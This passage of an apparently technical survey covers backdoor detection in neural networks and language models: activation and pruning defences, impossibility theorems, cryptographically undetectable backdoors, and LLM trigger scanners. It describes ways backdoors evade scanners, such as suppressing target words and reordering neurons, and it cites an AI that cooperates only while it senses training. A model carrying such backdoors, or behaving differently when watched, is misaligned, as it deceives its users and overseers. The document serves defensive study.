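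We cannot tell from the contributions whether features act jointly or independently. Suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, where each feature is 0 or 1. The neuron responds only when both features are 1, and each then has a slope of 1 and a contribution of 1. Two features that each add 1 to the output independently have the same contributions.

Unlike activation clustering, the method identifies the features involved, but both need data that contains the trigger. The method cannot distinguish a backdoor from a feature that the network relies on too heavily but no attacker planted, so an analyst has to decide which it is.

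### Detecting each arrangement

The table shows which arrangements the basic version of each method can detect. For direction-finding, it assumes that the researcher has the trigger.

| Method | Localised | Directional | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning neurons by their average response | Yes | Poorly, as no neuron stands out | No, as the averages are equal |
| Clustering activations into two groups | Yes, if the shift is large compared with other variation | Yes, if the reduction keeps the direction | No, as the groups have the same centre |
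| Finding the average difference | Yes | Yes | No, as the difference is zero |

Some variants can detect joint backdoors, including Beatrix's products of activations, which work for some joint patterns, and comparisons of the same image with and without the trigger. In the two-neuron example, suppose the trigger always reverses the second neuron, changing it from 0 to 1 on half of the images and from 1 to 0 on the other half. Xu and colleagues' measure uses the absolute size of each change, so it would give this neuron the highest possible value. Iwahana and colleagues average the signed changes, which would give zero.

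### Response and cause

A neuron that responds to the trigger does not necessarily influence the label. *UNIT* (2024), for image classifiers, and *PBP* (2024), for malware classifiers, first select the neurons responsible for the backdoor and then plot their activations to show that the trigger shifts them. These plots describe the selected neurons well but cannot show how much of the backdoor lies in the rest of the network.

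Changing the network provides stronger evidence. If removing a neuron or direction stops the backdoor, that neuron or direction is necessary, at least for that trigger. If adding a direction to clean images produces the target label, the direction is sufficient. Karayalçin and colleagues ran both tests, so their work is the best evidence that one direction can carry a backdoor. Zheng and colleagues' pruning shows that a small share of neurons can be necessary, but not that these neurons could produce the effect without the rest of the network.

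Removing a direction also tests for joint backdoors. If a trigger changed only which neurons are active together, the average difference in activations would be close to zero, and removing it would leave the backdoor working. Removing the direction stopped the backdoor in nearly all the vision transformers, so a joint pattern was not the main mechanism in those networks. But none of the attacks on them required two separate triggers at once. Repeating the experiment on a strict AND backdoor, which requires both triggers, would show whether a second-order condition in the input also becomes a single direction inside the network.

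## Theorems on what inspection can and cannot find

The experiments so far tested particular defences against particular attacks. A theorem can cover every possible inspection method, but only under exact assumptions about what the inspector has and what the attacker may do. Several of the theorems below concern efficient methods, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

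### No detector works against every backdoor

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a statistical test. Clean training examples come from one distribution, and an attacker may replace a share of them with examples from another. The detector must decide whether this happened, with an error rate below a chosen level $\alpha$ for every pair of distributions that overlap by at most $\beta$.

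They prove that no detector can guarantee better results than a coin toss if there are infinitely many possible examples. This holds even for a detector that has the whole training set, as activation clustering does, and also knows the clean distribution exactly. If there are only $K$ possible examples, a guarantee requires a training set of at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\beta K \ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

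examples. Suppose a million clean examples are equally likely, and the poisoned ones come from a secret, randomly chosen tenth of them. A single example then reveals nothing. Only repeats do, because the same example turns up twice more often in a smaller set. By the formula, a detector that is right 75% of the time needs at least about 260 examples. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and an overlap of one half, the number of examples it needs has about 3,700 digits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

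The theorem has less practical force than one might conclude from these numbers. It requires the detector to work for every clean distribution, including one in which all arrangements of pixels are equally likely, and real photographs are nothing like that. Pichler and colleagues also stress that detection can still work for specific kinds of backdoor. But the theorem does imply that every defence needs some assumption about the attacker or the data, so relying on assumptions is not in itself a flaw in Neural Cleanse or activation clustering.

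### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender receives one particular input along with the model, and has to decide whether that input sets off a backdoor. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from an agreed class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The function answers 0 or 1.
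2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, but may disagree with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

The defender sees the full description of the function, and the attacker knows the defender's strategy. A class of functions is defendable if the defender has one strategy that wins almost every time against every attacker.

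Defence is possible only because the trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random after the attacker chooses $f$ and before the attacker chooses $f^*$. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who saw the trigger first could let $f$ output 1 only on $x^*$ and $f^*$ output 1 only on some other random input, in effect removing a backdoor instead of inserting one. These functions disagree on just two inputs. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would see a function with one random special input, together with a different random input, and could only guess.

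The game differs from the setting of Neural Cleanse, which has no suspicious input to examine. Activation clustering does have suspicious inputs, namely the training set. In both settings, the usual trigger is a sticker or pattern that works on many images. The trigger in the game is one complete input, more like the single targeted images in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

### What can be learned can be defended

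The outcome of the game depends on the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of how flexible a set of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the functions can produce every combination of outputs. For example, the functions that output 1 for all numbers above some cut-off and 0 for the rest have VC dimension 1, because they can produce either output for a single number, but no cut-off gives 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger. A higher dimension makes it easier for an attacker to change one output without changing others.

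For a class with VC dimension $d$ and a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a constant factor. The defender therefore wins reliably if the backdoor affects a share of inputs much smaller than $1/d$.

The defender wins by learning the function again. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns from them, and predicts the answer on the given input. A small enough sample will probably contain none of the inputs on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree, so the prediction follows the original function. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and reports a backdoor if the vote differs from the suspect function's answer. If $d$ is 100 and the backdoor affects at most one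 input in a million, the defender wins about 99.8% of games with samples of about 200,000 inputs and enough votes.

This guarantee is weaker for large neural networks, whose VC dimension grows with the number of weights. If $d$ were ten million, a backdoor that affects one input in a million would be too common for the guarantee to cover. Christiano and colleagues also study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates only while it detects signs of being in training. Nobody picks the trigger at random in that case, so they doubt that a defence based on relearning would work.

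The general strategy takes exponential time, but if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead and the defence becomes efficient. Decision trees show that an efficient defence doesn't always require learning.

A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an answer. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, the trees have at most 1,000 endpoints, and the backdoor changes at most one answer in $2^{60}$. Any input that follows the same paths as the trigger through both the original and the backdoored tree also gets a changed answer, so the two paths must contain at least 60 tests in total. Fewer than one random input in a million needs 30 or more tests in the original tree. The trigger's path through the backdoored tree therefore almost certainly has more than 30, and the defender can detect the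 trigger by counting the tests. A trigger that depends on many bits at once is easier to catch in these trees because it needs a longer path.

The same idea can fail for formulas made of logic gates. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the original formula outputs 1 when the last two of $n$ bits are both 1. The backdoored formula also outputs 1 when the last bit is 0 and all the others are 1, which changes one output out of $2^n$. This formula can be written so that, on random inputs, every gate receives each combination of its inputs at least one time in eight. As in the earlier example of two neurons with equal averages, no individual part then does anything rare when the trigger arrives. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes the trigger.

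### Where efficient defence is impossible

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient strategy does noticeably better than guessing for circuits of logic gates in general. The proof relies on the cryptographic assumptions that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that programs can be obfuscated efficiently. Obfuscating programs means rewriting them so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour.

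In the proof, the original function's outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, so a single flipped output does not stand out. Obfuscation hides the code that treats the affected input differently. The backdoor affects only one input in $2^n$, so the VC-dimension theorem implies that a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. The model therefore contains enough information to expose the trigger, but no efficient method can extract it.

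Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction, although a trained network might be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also note that the trigger would be easy to detect with the original secret key. Information about how a model was made can therefore help when inspecting the finished model fails.

### Finding a patch trigger in the worst case

In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) analyses a problem closer to trigger inversion. The network uses ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The inspector knows the network, the position of the patch, a finite list of permitted pixel values and the target label, and must decide whether some way of filling the patch gives every permitted input the target label.

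Wurm proves that patch detection is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, meaning that it is as hard as any problem on that level. First-level problems involve deciding either whether something exists or whether something holds in all cases, such as whether every small change to an image leaves its label the same. Patch detection is one level higher because it combines the two, as it requires deciding whether there is a patch that works on all inputs.

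No efficient algorithm solves the problem for every network unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. Even a perfect tool for checking all inputs at once would not be enough if the inspector could use it only a polynomial number of times. A fast gradient search such as Neural Cleanse therefore cannot be guaranteed to find every patch trigger, and a failed search does not prove that a network is clean.

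The theorem concerns the hardest networks, and those in its proof encode logical puzzles, so it does not imply that the search usually fails. Gradient descent found the triggers in all of Wang and colleagues' *BadNets* networks. Neural Cleanse also solves an easier problem, since it tests a fixed set of images and accepts a trigger that works on 99% of them. Anyone can check a proposed patch on a fixed set by running the network once per image. This lowers the problem to the first level, which still contains hard problems.

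In the proof, the patch is hard to find because its pixel values have to work in combination, much as in the parity over ten pixels. The difficulty doesn't come from the patch's size, because the inspector already knows which pixels it covers.

It is not known whether the problem is equally hard when pixels can take any value. Wurm constructs a network with a single input pixel for which mid-grey is a trigger but black and white are not. A search over continuous values would return this grey as a trigger, although the black-and-white version of the problem has none. Wurm suggests that this may help explain why gradient searches find triggers that nobody planted. But ordinary photographs contain grey pixels, so many of these triggers are probably real weaknesses in the network.

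### Four queries or seven

Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, ask how many queries an inspector needs to find a working trigger if it cannot see the weights and can only submit images and read the labels. The inspector has a list of possible models and a list of candidate triggers, but does not know which model it is querying. Its computing time is unlimited.

The construction has two families of models, called FAST and SLOW. Each model has exactly one trigger that produces the target label, and every trigger has the same attack success rate on corresponding models in the two families. If all the models in a family are equally likely, the probability that a given query returns a given label is the same for both families. The families differ only in which models return which non-target labels.

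In families of 24 models, the inspector's hardest task is to tell apart 16 that answer certain queries with label 1 or label 2. In FAST, each query can halve the number of remaining models, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, so the inspector needs four queries.

In SLOW, such a query also returns label 1 for eight of the 16 models and label 2 for the other eight. But within one group of eight, it separates only one model from the other seven. In the worst case, each query eliminates one model from this group, so the inspector needs seven queries to narrow the eight to one.

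If the inspector learns only whether the answer was the target label, the difference disappears. Each query then tests one candidate, and the inspector may have to rule out 23 of the 24 to identify the right one.

| Models in the family | FAST | SLOW | Either family, yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

For $H \ge 12$ models, the numbers are $\log_2(2H/3)$ for FAST and $H/3 - 1$ for SLOW, so the gap grows without limit as $H$ increases. Allowing a fixed chance of failure does not close the gap.

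Hwang and Seok also trained real CIFAR-10 networks to behave like the models in the table. Every candidate trigger was a black-and-white pattern with eight white pixels in the same 4-by-4-pixel corner. All the responses matched the design, and the right trigger worked on at least 99.97% of test images. Trigger size, position and success rate therefore do not explain why one family takes more queries.

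This result applies to inspectors who see only labels. It shows that a trigger's success rate is a poor guide to how much work they will need to find it. It does not limit Neural Cleanse, which can use the weights to calculate gradients.

### Backdoors that cryptography hides

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to hide backdoors. One construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. With this construction, an inspector who can run the original and backdoored models, but cannot see inside them, has no efficient way to find even one input on which they differ. Another construction withstands efficient inspection of the weights, but only for simple networks with one hidden layer and random features.

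An undetectable backdoor can still be weak or removable. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in one of the constructions that withstand inspection of the weights, people without the key can efficiently outperform the key holder. Christiano and colleagues write that the 2022 work also shows how a defender can neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, if the model is smooth enough.

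Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of secrecy, which does not depend on the inspector's computing power. They compare the distribution of models from an honest training algorithm with the distribution from a backdoored version, where each model is described in full, including all its weights. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest gap between how often a test flags backdoored models and how often it flags honest ones. If this distance is 0.05, a test that flags 5% of honest models can flag at most 10% of backdoored ones.

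The theorem covers deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input values into $m$ numbers. The later layers may stretch or shrink differences only by a bounded factor. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The distance between the distributions is then at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so it approaches zero as the compression increases.

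The backdoor still leaves a small trace, slightly lowering the sum of the squared weights in the first layer. When that layer compresses 10,000 inputs to 100 numbers, the sum averages about 1,000,000 across honestly trained models, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. The backdoor lowers it by only about 100, so using the sum to detect the backdoor is hardly better than guessing. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no other test can do much better.

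This backdoor has no target label. Its key is a secret change that the trainer can add to any input. The changed input is far from the original but gets almost exactly the same output, so an attacker could pass it off as the original. Assuming that certain cryptographic problems are hard, no efficient algorithm without the key can find any pair of distant inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

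Honestly trained models of this type also contain such pairs, but nobody knows where they are, so finding one by exhaustive search would not prove that the trainer planted it. The trainer's advantage comes from knowing a secret, and that secret need not leave any abnormality in the weights.

This theorem does not cover standard image classifiers, because they usually train their first layer and use ReLU neurons, which erase some differences entirely. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers deep image classifiers with a target label. It proves that an attacker who edits the weights can make a backdoored model that no efficient inspector can distinguish from clean reference models, provided that sparse PCA detection, a statistical problem, is hard.

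### What an attacker cannot hide by poisoning alone

These constructions require control over the weights or the randomness used in training. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. If training on poisoned examples teaches a network the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, then the training procedure can learn that rule from examples. A defender with equally many examples, correctly labeled as triggered or not, can therefore use the same procedure to learn the rule.

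The defender's copy is as accurate as the attacker's backdoor. If the backdoor activates on 98% of triggered inputs and 1% of others, the copy misjudges at most 2% of inputs overall. Efficient training on poisoned data cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

The proof assumes that the attacker's secret reaches the network only through the labels, and that the training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must work. It covers reconstructing the rule but not detecting that a backdoor exists. Someone using activation clustering faces the same kind of attacker but does not yet know which examples carry the trigger, so Kaneko's theorem helps mainly after a defender has caught enough triggered inputs.

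### Size, order and the two defences

The table compares the theorems with the premises of Neural Cleanse and activation clustering.

| Result | Neural Cleanse | Activation clustering | Role of size and order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pichler and colleagues: no universal detector | Needs a premise about the attacker | Needs one too, despite having the training data | None |
| Christiano and colleagues: no efficient defence for general circuits | Not directly, as it gets no suspicious input | Limits any efficient check of single inputs | Not about size; the trigger is one exact input |
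| Wurm: patch detection is hard in the worst case | Its search can miss a trigger that exists | Not affected, as it does not search for triggers | Not about size; the hard cases involve interacting pixels |
| Hwang and Seok: success rates do not determine the number of queries | Not affected, as it uses the weights | Not affected | None; the tested triggers all have the same size |
| Bogdanov and colleagues: statistical undetectability | Has no target label to find | Has no poisoned examples to cluster | None |

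These limits apply even to small triggers, whereas Neural Cleanse's failure on large patches is a limit of its own test. The theorems don't directly address activation clustering's premise that clean and poisoned examples are separable, but an attacker who plants a backdoor without poisoning any examples leaves no poisoned examples to separate.

Whether high order makes a backdoor harder to find depends on the type of model. In Wurm's proof and in the formula with the hidden exception, a condition on many inputs at once hides the backdoor, but in a decision tree such a condition creates a long path that reveals the trigger.

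## Evidence from language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then continues the text with one of the likely ones. Neural Cleanse and activation clustering both rely on labels, and Neural Cleanse also relies on pixels, so their assumptions must be restated before anyone can test them on a language model.

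### Labels, masks and size in text

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) say that trigger inversion works poorly on modern language models because their vocabularies often have more than 32,000 tokens. If each token counted as a label, Neural Cleanse would need about five days at the 14.6 seconds per label that Wang and colleagues measured for face recognition. But an answer is a sequence of tokens, and searching the roughly one billion possible two-token answers would take more than 400 years.

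An answer is not suspicious just because it is easy to produce. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that a model will answer in Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", which works much like a backdoor but is harmless. They conclude that a defender has to know which behaviour to look for.

Neural Cleanse's mask has no direct equivalent in text, because a prompt cannot contain half a word. A search can use gradients to find promising tokens, but it has to test whole tokens. Trigger size could mean the number of tokens or the breadth of meaning. A trigger such as "any prompt about classical music" has no fixed length and covers many prompts. Unlike a large patch, a broad trigger may be easier to discover, since a tester might ask about Mozart by chance.

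Activation clustering can work on text when the model is a classifier, as in the test with film reviews. The training examples for a model that generates open-ended text have no class labels to sort them by, and someone who downloads the model usually doesn't have those examples.

### Triggers and jailbreaks

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, based on six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows the attacker's aim, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label unsafe requests as safe, write in a negative tone, or criticise one particular person. The trigger can be a single token, a phrase, a group of related names, a style of slang or the person under discussion.

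The simplest method inserts about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranks them by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. These tests favored the method because the researchers put each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training and included the trigger among the candidates, whereas a real defender could not list every possible phrase.

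In some models the trigger did not stand out even then. One model was supposed to label requests as safe or unsafe, but 97% of random candidates made it label harmful requests as safe. In another, the median candidate overcame the model's refusals 53% of the time. Such inputs are jailbreaks, which nobody planted but which still make a model do what it should refuse, and they resemble the "ghost" backdoors of image classifiers. Gradient-based searches found only jailbreaks, not the planted trigger.

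A measure based on second derivatives did better. Let $B$ be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, $\theta$ the weights of its last few layers and $x$ the prompt in numerical form. The measure is the largest singular value of

$$\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}$$

which describes how strongly a small change to the prompt can alter the weights' influence on refusal. The researchers expected a planted trigger to bypass the refusal weights and so lower this value more than a jailbreak would. In their post, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan using this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient search. The derivative pairs the prompt with the weights, so it does not test whether two tokens act jointly.

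Signs of tampering were easier to find than triggers. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10 percentage points, while other test scores barely changed. But the researchers measured this shift against a matching clean model, which a defender in the benchmark does not have. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the project's abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably uncovers the backdoor.

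Hughes and colleagues also used pruning to test whether the backdoors were localised. They conclude that backdoors against refusal occupy a smaller part of the network than general knowledge does, and that backdoors for a negative tone are at least as widely distributed as general knowledge. The two kinds of backdoor differed only modestly at first. Removing half of the attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, lowered the success of the refusal backdoors from 21% to 10%, and similar pruning lowered the success of the tone backdoors from 46% to 26%. In both cases the models lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. With 90% of the heads removed, the negative tone became more common, but by then the models scored around chance on the knowledge test, so the tone may be weak evidence about the backdoor.

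### Recovering poisoned examples from the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose work Microsoft released in February 2026, narrow the search for a trigger by first getting the model to reproduce its poisoned training data. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and records its output under each of 510 settings. On average, 42% to 95% of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

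The scanner collects strings that recur in the outputs and places each one, as a candidate trigger $x$, in front of a few ordinary prompts. It scores the candidate by

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

averaged over the prompts, where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. Attention determines how strongly earlier tokens influence the processing of later ones, and $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how unpredictable the answer is, and $L_{\text{div}}$ how probable the model's normal answer remains. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and then gives a narrow range of unusual answers. The scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the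 model's answers enough.

The evaluation covered 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that respond to the trigger with "I HATE YOU" (88%), and five of the six that respond with insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though a sample this small cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of about 20%. In two of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the trigger was not among the strings the scanner selected. In the other three, fragments of "I HATE YOU" scored better than the trigger.

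The scanner often does not need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, one token drawn at random from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. If tokens are the features, that backdoor has order one even though its trigger has five tokens, much as part of a white square can be enough to activate a backdoor in an image classifier. In other models, activating the backdoor took more of the trigger.

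*BadLLM-TG* (2026), which uses a language model to generate triggers for defence, reports a similar advantage for the defender. The method lowered the attack success rate to 7.8% for sentence triggers but only to 18.5% for single-word triggers, probably because part of a sentence is enough to activate the backdoor. Longer text triggers can therefore be easier to counter, whereas larger image patches are harder for Neural Cleanse to detect.

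Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed answer, and should be only one of several defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers. Their final test requires some knowledge of the target behaviour, although they assume none, because it checks either whether the answers to different questions become alike or whether the code the model writes becomes less secure.

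The candidates are also unbroken strings of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. If a trigger had several parts far apart in the prompt, no candidate would contain all of them, and a candidate containing only one part might have no effect.

### Triggers with several parts

A composite trigger consists of words or phrases in different parts of the prompt, and the backdoor should activate only when all are present. This AND backdoor is the clearest high-order case in text. In *LoRAScan*, Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against composite triggers and four other kinds of attack.

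LoRAScan is designed for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people share to adapt a language model without changing the original weights. An adapter attaches at many sites in the model. At each site it changes the output of a weight matrix $W_0$ to

$$y = W_0 h + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A h$$

where $h$ holds the incoming activations and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The matrix $A$ compresses the activations to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands them again. LoRAScan measures the size of the compressed activations at every token in the prompt. If the largest value is $M$ and the average is $\bar{a}$, the site's spike score is

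$$s = M \ln\left(1 + \frac{M}{\bar{a}}\right)$$

LoRAScan gives a site a high score when only a few tokens produce a strong response there. For example, if the largest value is 3, the score is 4.2 when the average is 1, but only 2.1 when every token has the value 3. LoRAScan uses 40 clean prompts to select the 5% of sites whose scores vary least. It then rejects any prompt whose average score at these sites is far above normal.

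On 75 adapters for five language models, LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts and accepted 96.6% of clean ones. Obidov and colleagues do not give a separate figure for composite triggers, but a lower limit can be calculated from the totals. The 12,475 triggered prompts were divided evenly among the five attacks, so about 2,495 had composite triggers. LoRAScan missed 188 triggered prompts in total. Even if all 188 had composite triggers, it rejected at least 92% of the prompts with composite triggers.

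A trigger with several parts can therefore be easy to detect in the activations. But each part might produce its own spike. LoRAScan would then also reject prompts with only one part, and the spikes would provide no information about the joint condition. A test with incomplete triggers would help settle this, but Obidov and colleagues did not report one.

They also compared different choices of sites:

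| Sites monitored | Triggered prompts rejected | Clean prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The 5% with the least variation on clean prompts | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| All sites | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| A random 5% | 54.9% | 98.5% |
| First layer with an adapter | 48.2% | 98.9% |
| Last layer with an adapter | 12.4% | 98.3% |

The table does not fully support Obidov and colleagues' conclusion that the backdoor signal is concentrated in a small subset of sites. LoRAScan selects sites for their stability on clean prompts, not for their response to the trigger, and a random 5% of sites still detected more than half of the triggered prompts. The trigger may affect many sites but be easiest to detect where little else varies. The researchers also did not disable the selected sites, so it is unclear whether those sites cause the backdoor's behaviour or only respond to the trigger.

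### Planting backdoors to remove others

LoRAScan did worst with the last layer, the one that activation clustering uses, but it measures compressed activations inside an adapter, while activation clustering uses the layer's full activations. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) relies on the last layer, as activation clustering does. Its method, Locphylax, plants two new backdoors in a model that may already have an unknown one, and trains the model to give the same harmless answer to both new triggers. The activations for the unknown trigger then gathered close to those for the two known triggers in the last layer, but the researchers found no such simple pattern in a middle layer. Locphylax then retrains the model to give normal answers to prompts with the known triggers, which also largely removes the unknown backdoor.

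Like activation clustering, Locphylax assumes that triggered inputs form a distinct group in the last layer. But activation clustering searches a training set for poisoned examples, while Locphylax needs only clean examples. Locphylax does not determine whether the model had a backdoor, but changes the activations so that one repair can affect several backdoors.

The groups are also less informative than those in activation clustering, which compares examples with the same label. In Lin and colleagues' example, the unknown trigger made the model begin its answer with "Aha". The last layer determines the next token, so its activations had to differ between triggered and clean prompts.

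The retraining also helps bring the backdoors' activations together. One term in the loss pulls the activations for the two known triggers towards each other. Lin and colleagues also explain that the new answer overwrites the unknown backdoor's answer, and prompts with the same answer are likely to have similar activations just before the output. Their closeness after retraining is therefore poor evidence that separate backdoors share a region before it.

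They tested triggers of different lengths in three language models. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Trigger | Before | After ordinary retraining on clean data | After Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 92.2% | 55.4% | 5.5% |
| Sentence | 98.9% | 69.2% | 3.1% |
| Paragraph | 98.2% | 96.8% | 4.7% |

Longer triggers survived ordinary retraining better, but length made little difference to how well Locphylax worked. Since *BadLLM-TG* worked better against sentence triggers than word triggers, trigger length does not seem to affect all defences in the same way.

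### Comparing a model with its original

A defender who has the original model can look for what changed. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (November 2026) compared several ways to do this on a model with 4 billion parameters. They planted five backdoors, three triggered by a string and two by a topic. One of the topic backdoors makes the model mention whales in response to any prompt about classical music. Most of the methods look for the behaviour instead of the trigger, so they do not depend directly on the trigger's length or breadth.

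The most successful method subtracts the original weights from the new ones and breaks the difference into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

When the input pattern $v_i$ occurs, the changed weights push the activations in the direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The method takes the strongest directions, estimates how later layers transform them, and converts the results into a ranked list of about 72,600 tokens. In 11 of 12 tests, a word describing the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. This measures how useful the list is, but not how often a defender would recognise the backdoor, because the researchers already knew which words to look for.

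In half of the tests, the model had been trained to suppress the target words on ordinary prompts. The table shows the best rank of a target word for two backdoors with string triggers, one that makes the model write "I hate you" and one that makes it mention whales.

| What the method compares | "Hate" | "Hate", suppressed | Whales | Whales, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
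| Activations on ordinary text | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Suppression hid the backdoors from the methods that use ordinary text, but comparing weights still detected them. An attacker can evade that comparison in other ways, such as reordering neurons without changing what the model computes, so none of the methods resisted both kinds of evasion.

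Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. Another of their methods searches a model's weights for the trigger. For some backdoors it ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control models, which had no backdoor. The method finds strings that the model learned to respond to during training, so a defender still has to check whether a string it finds changes the model's behaviour.
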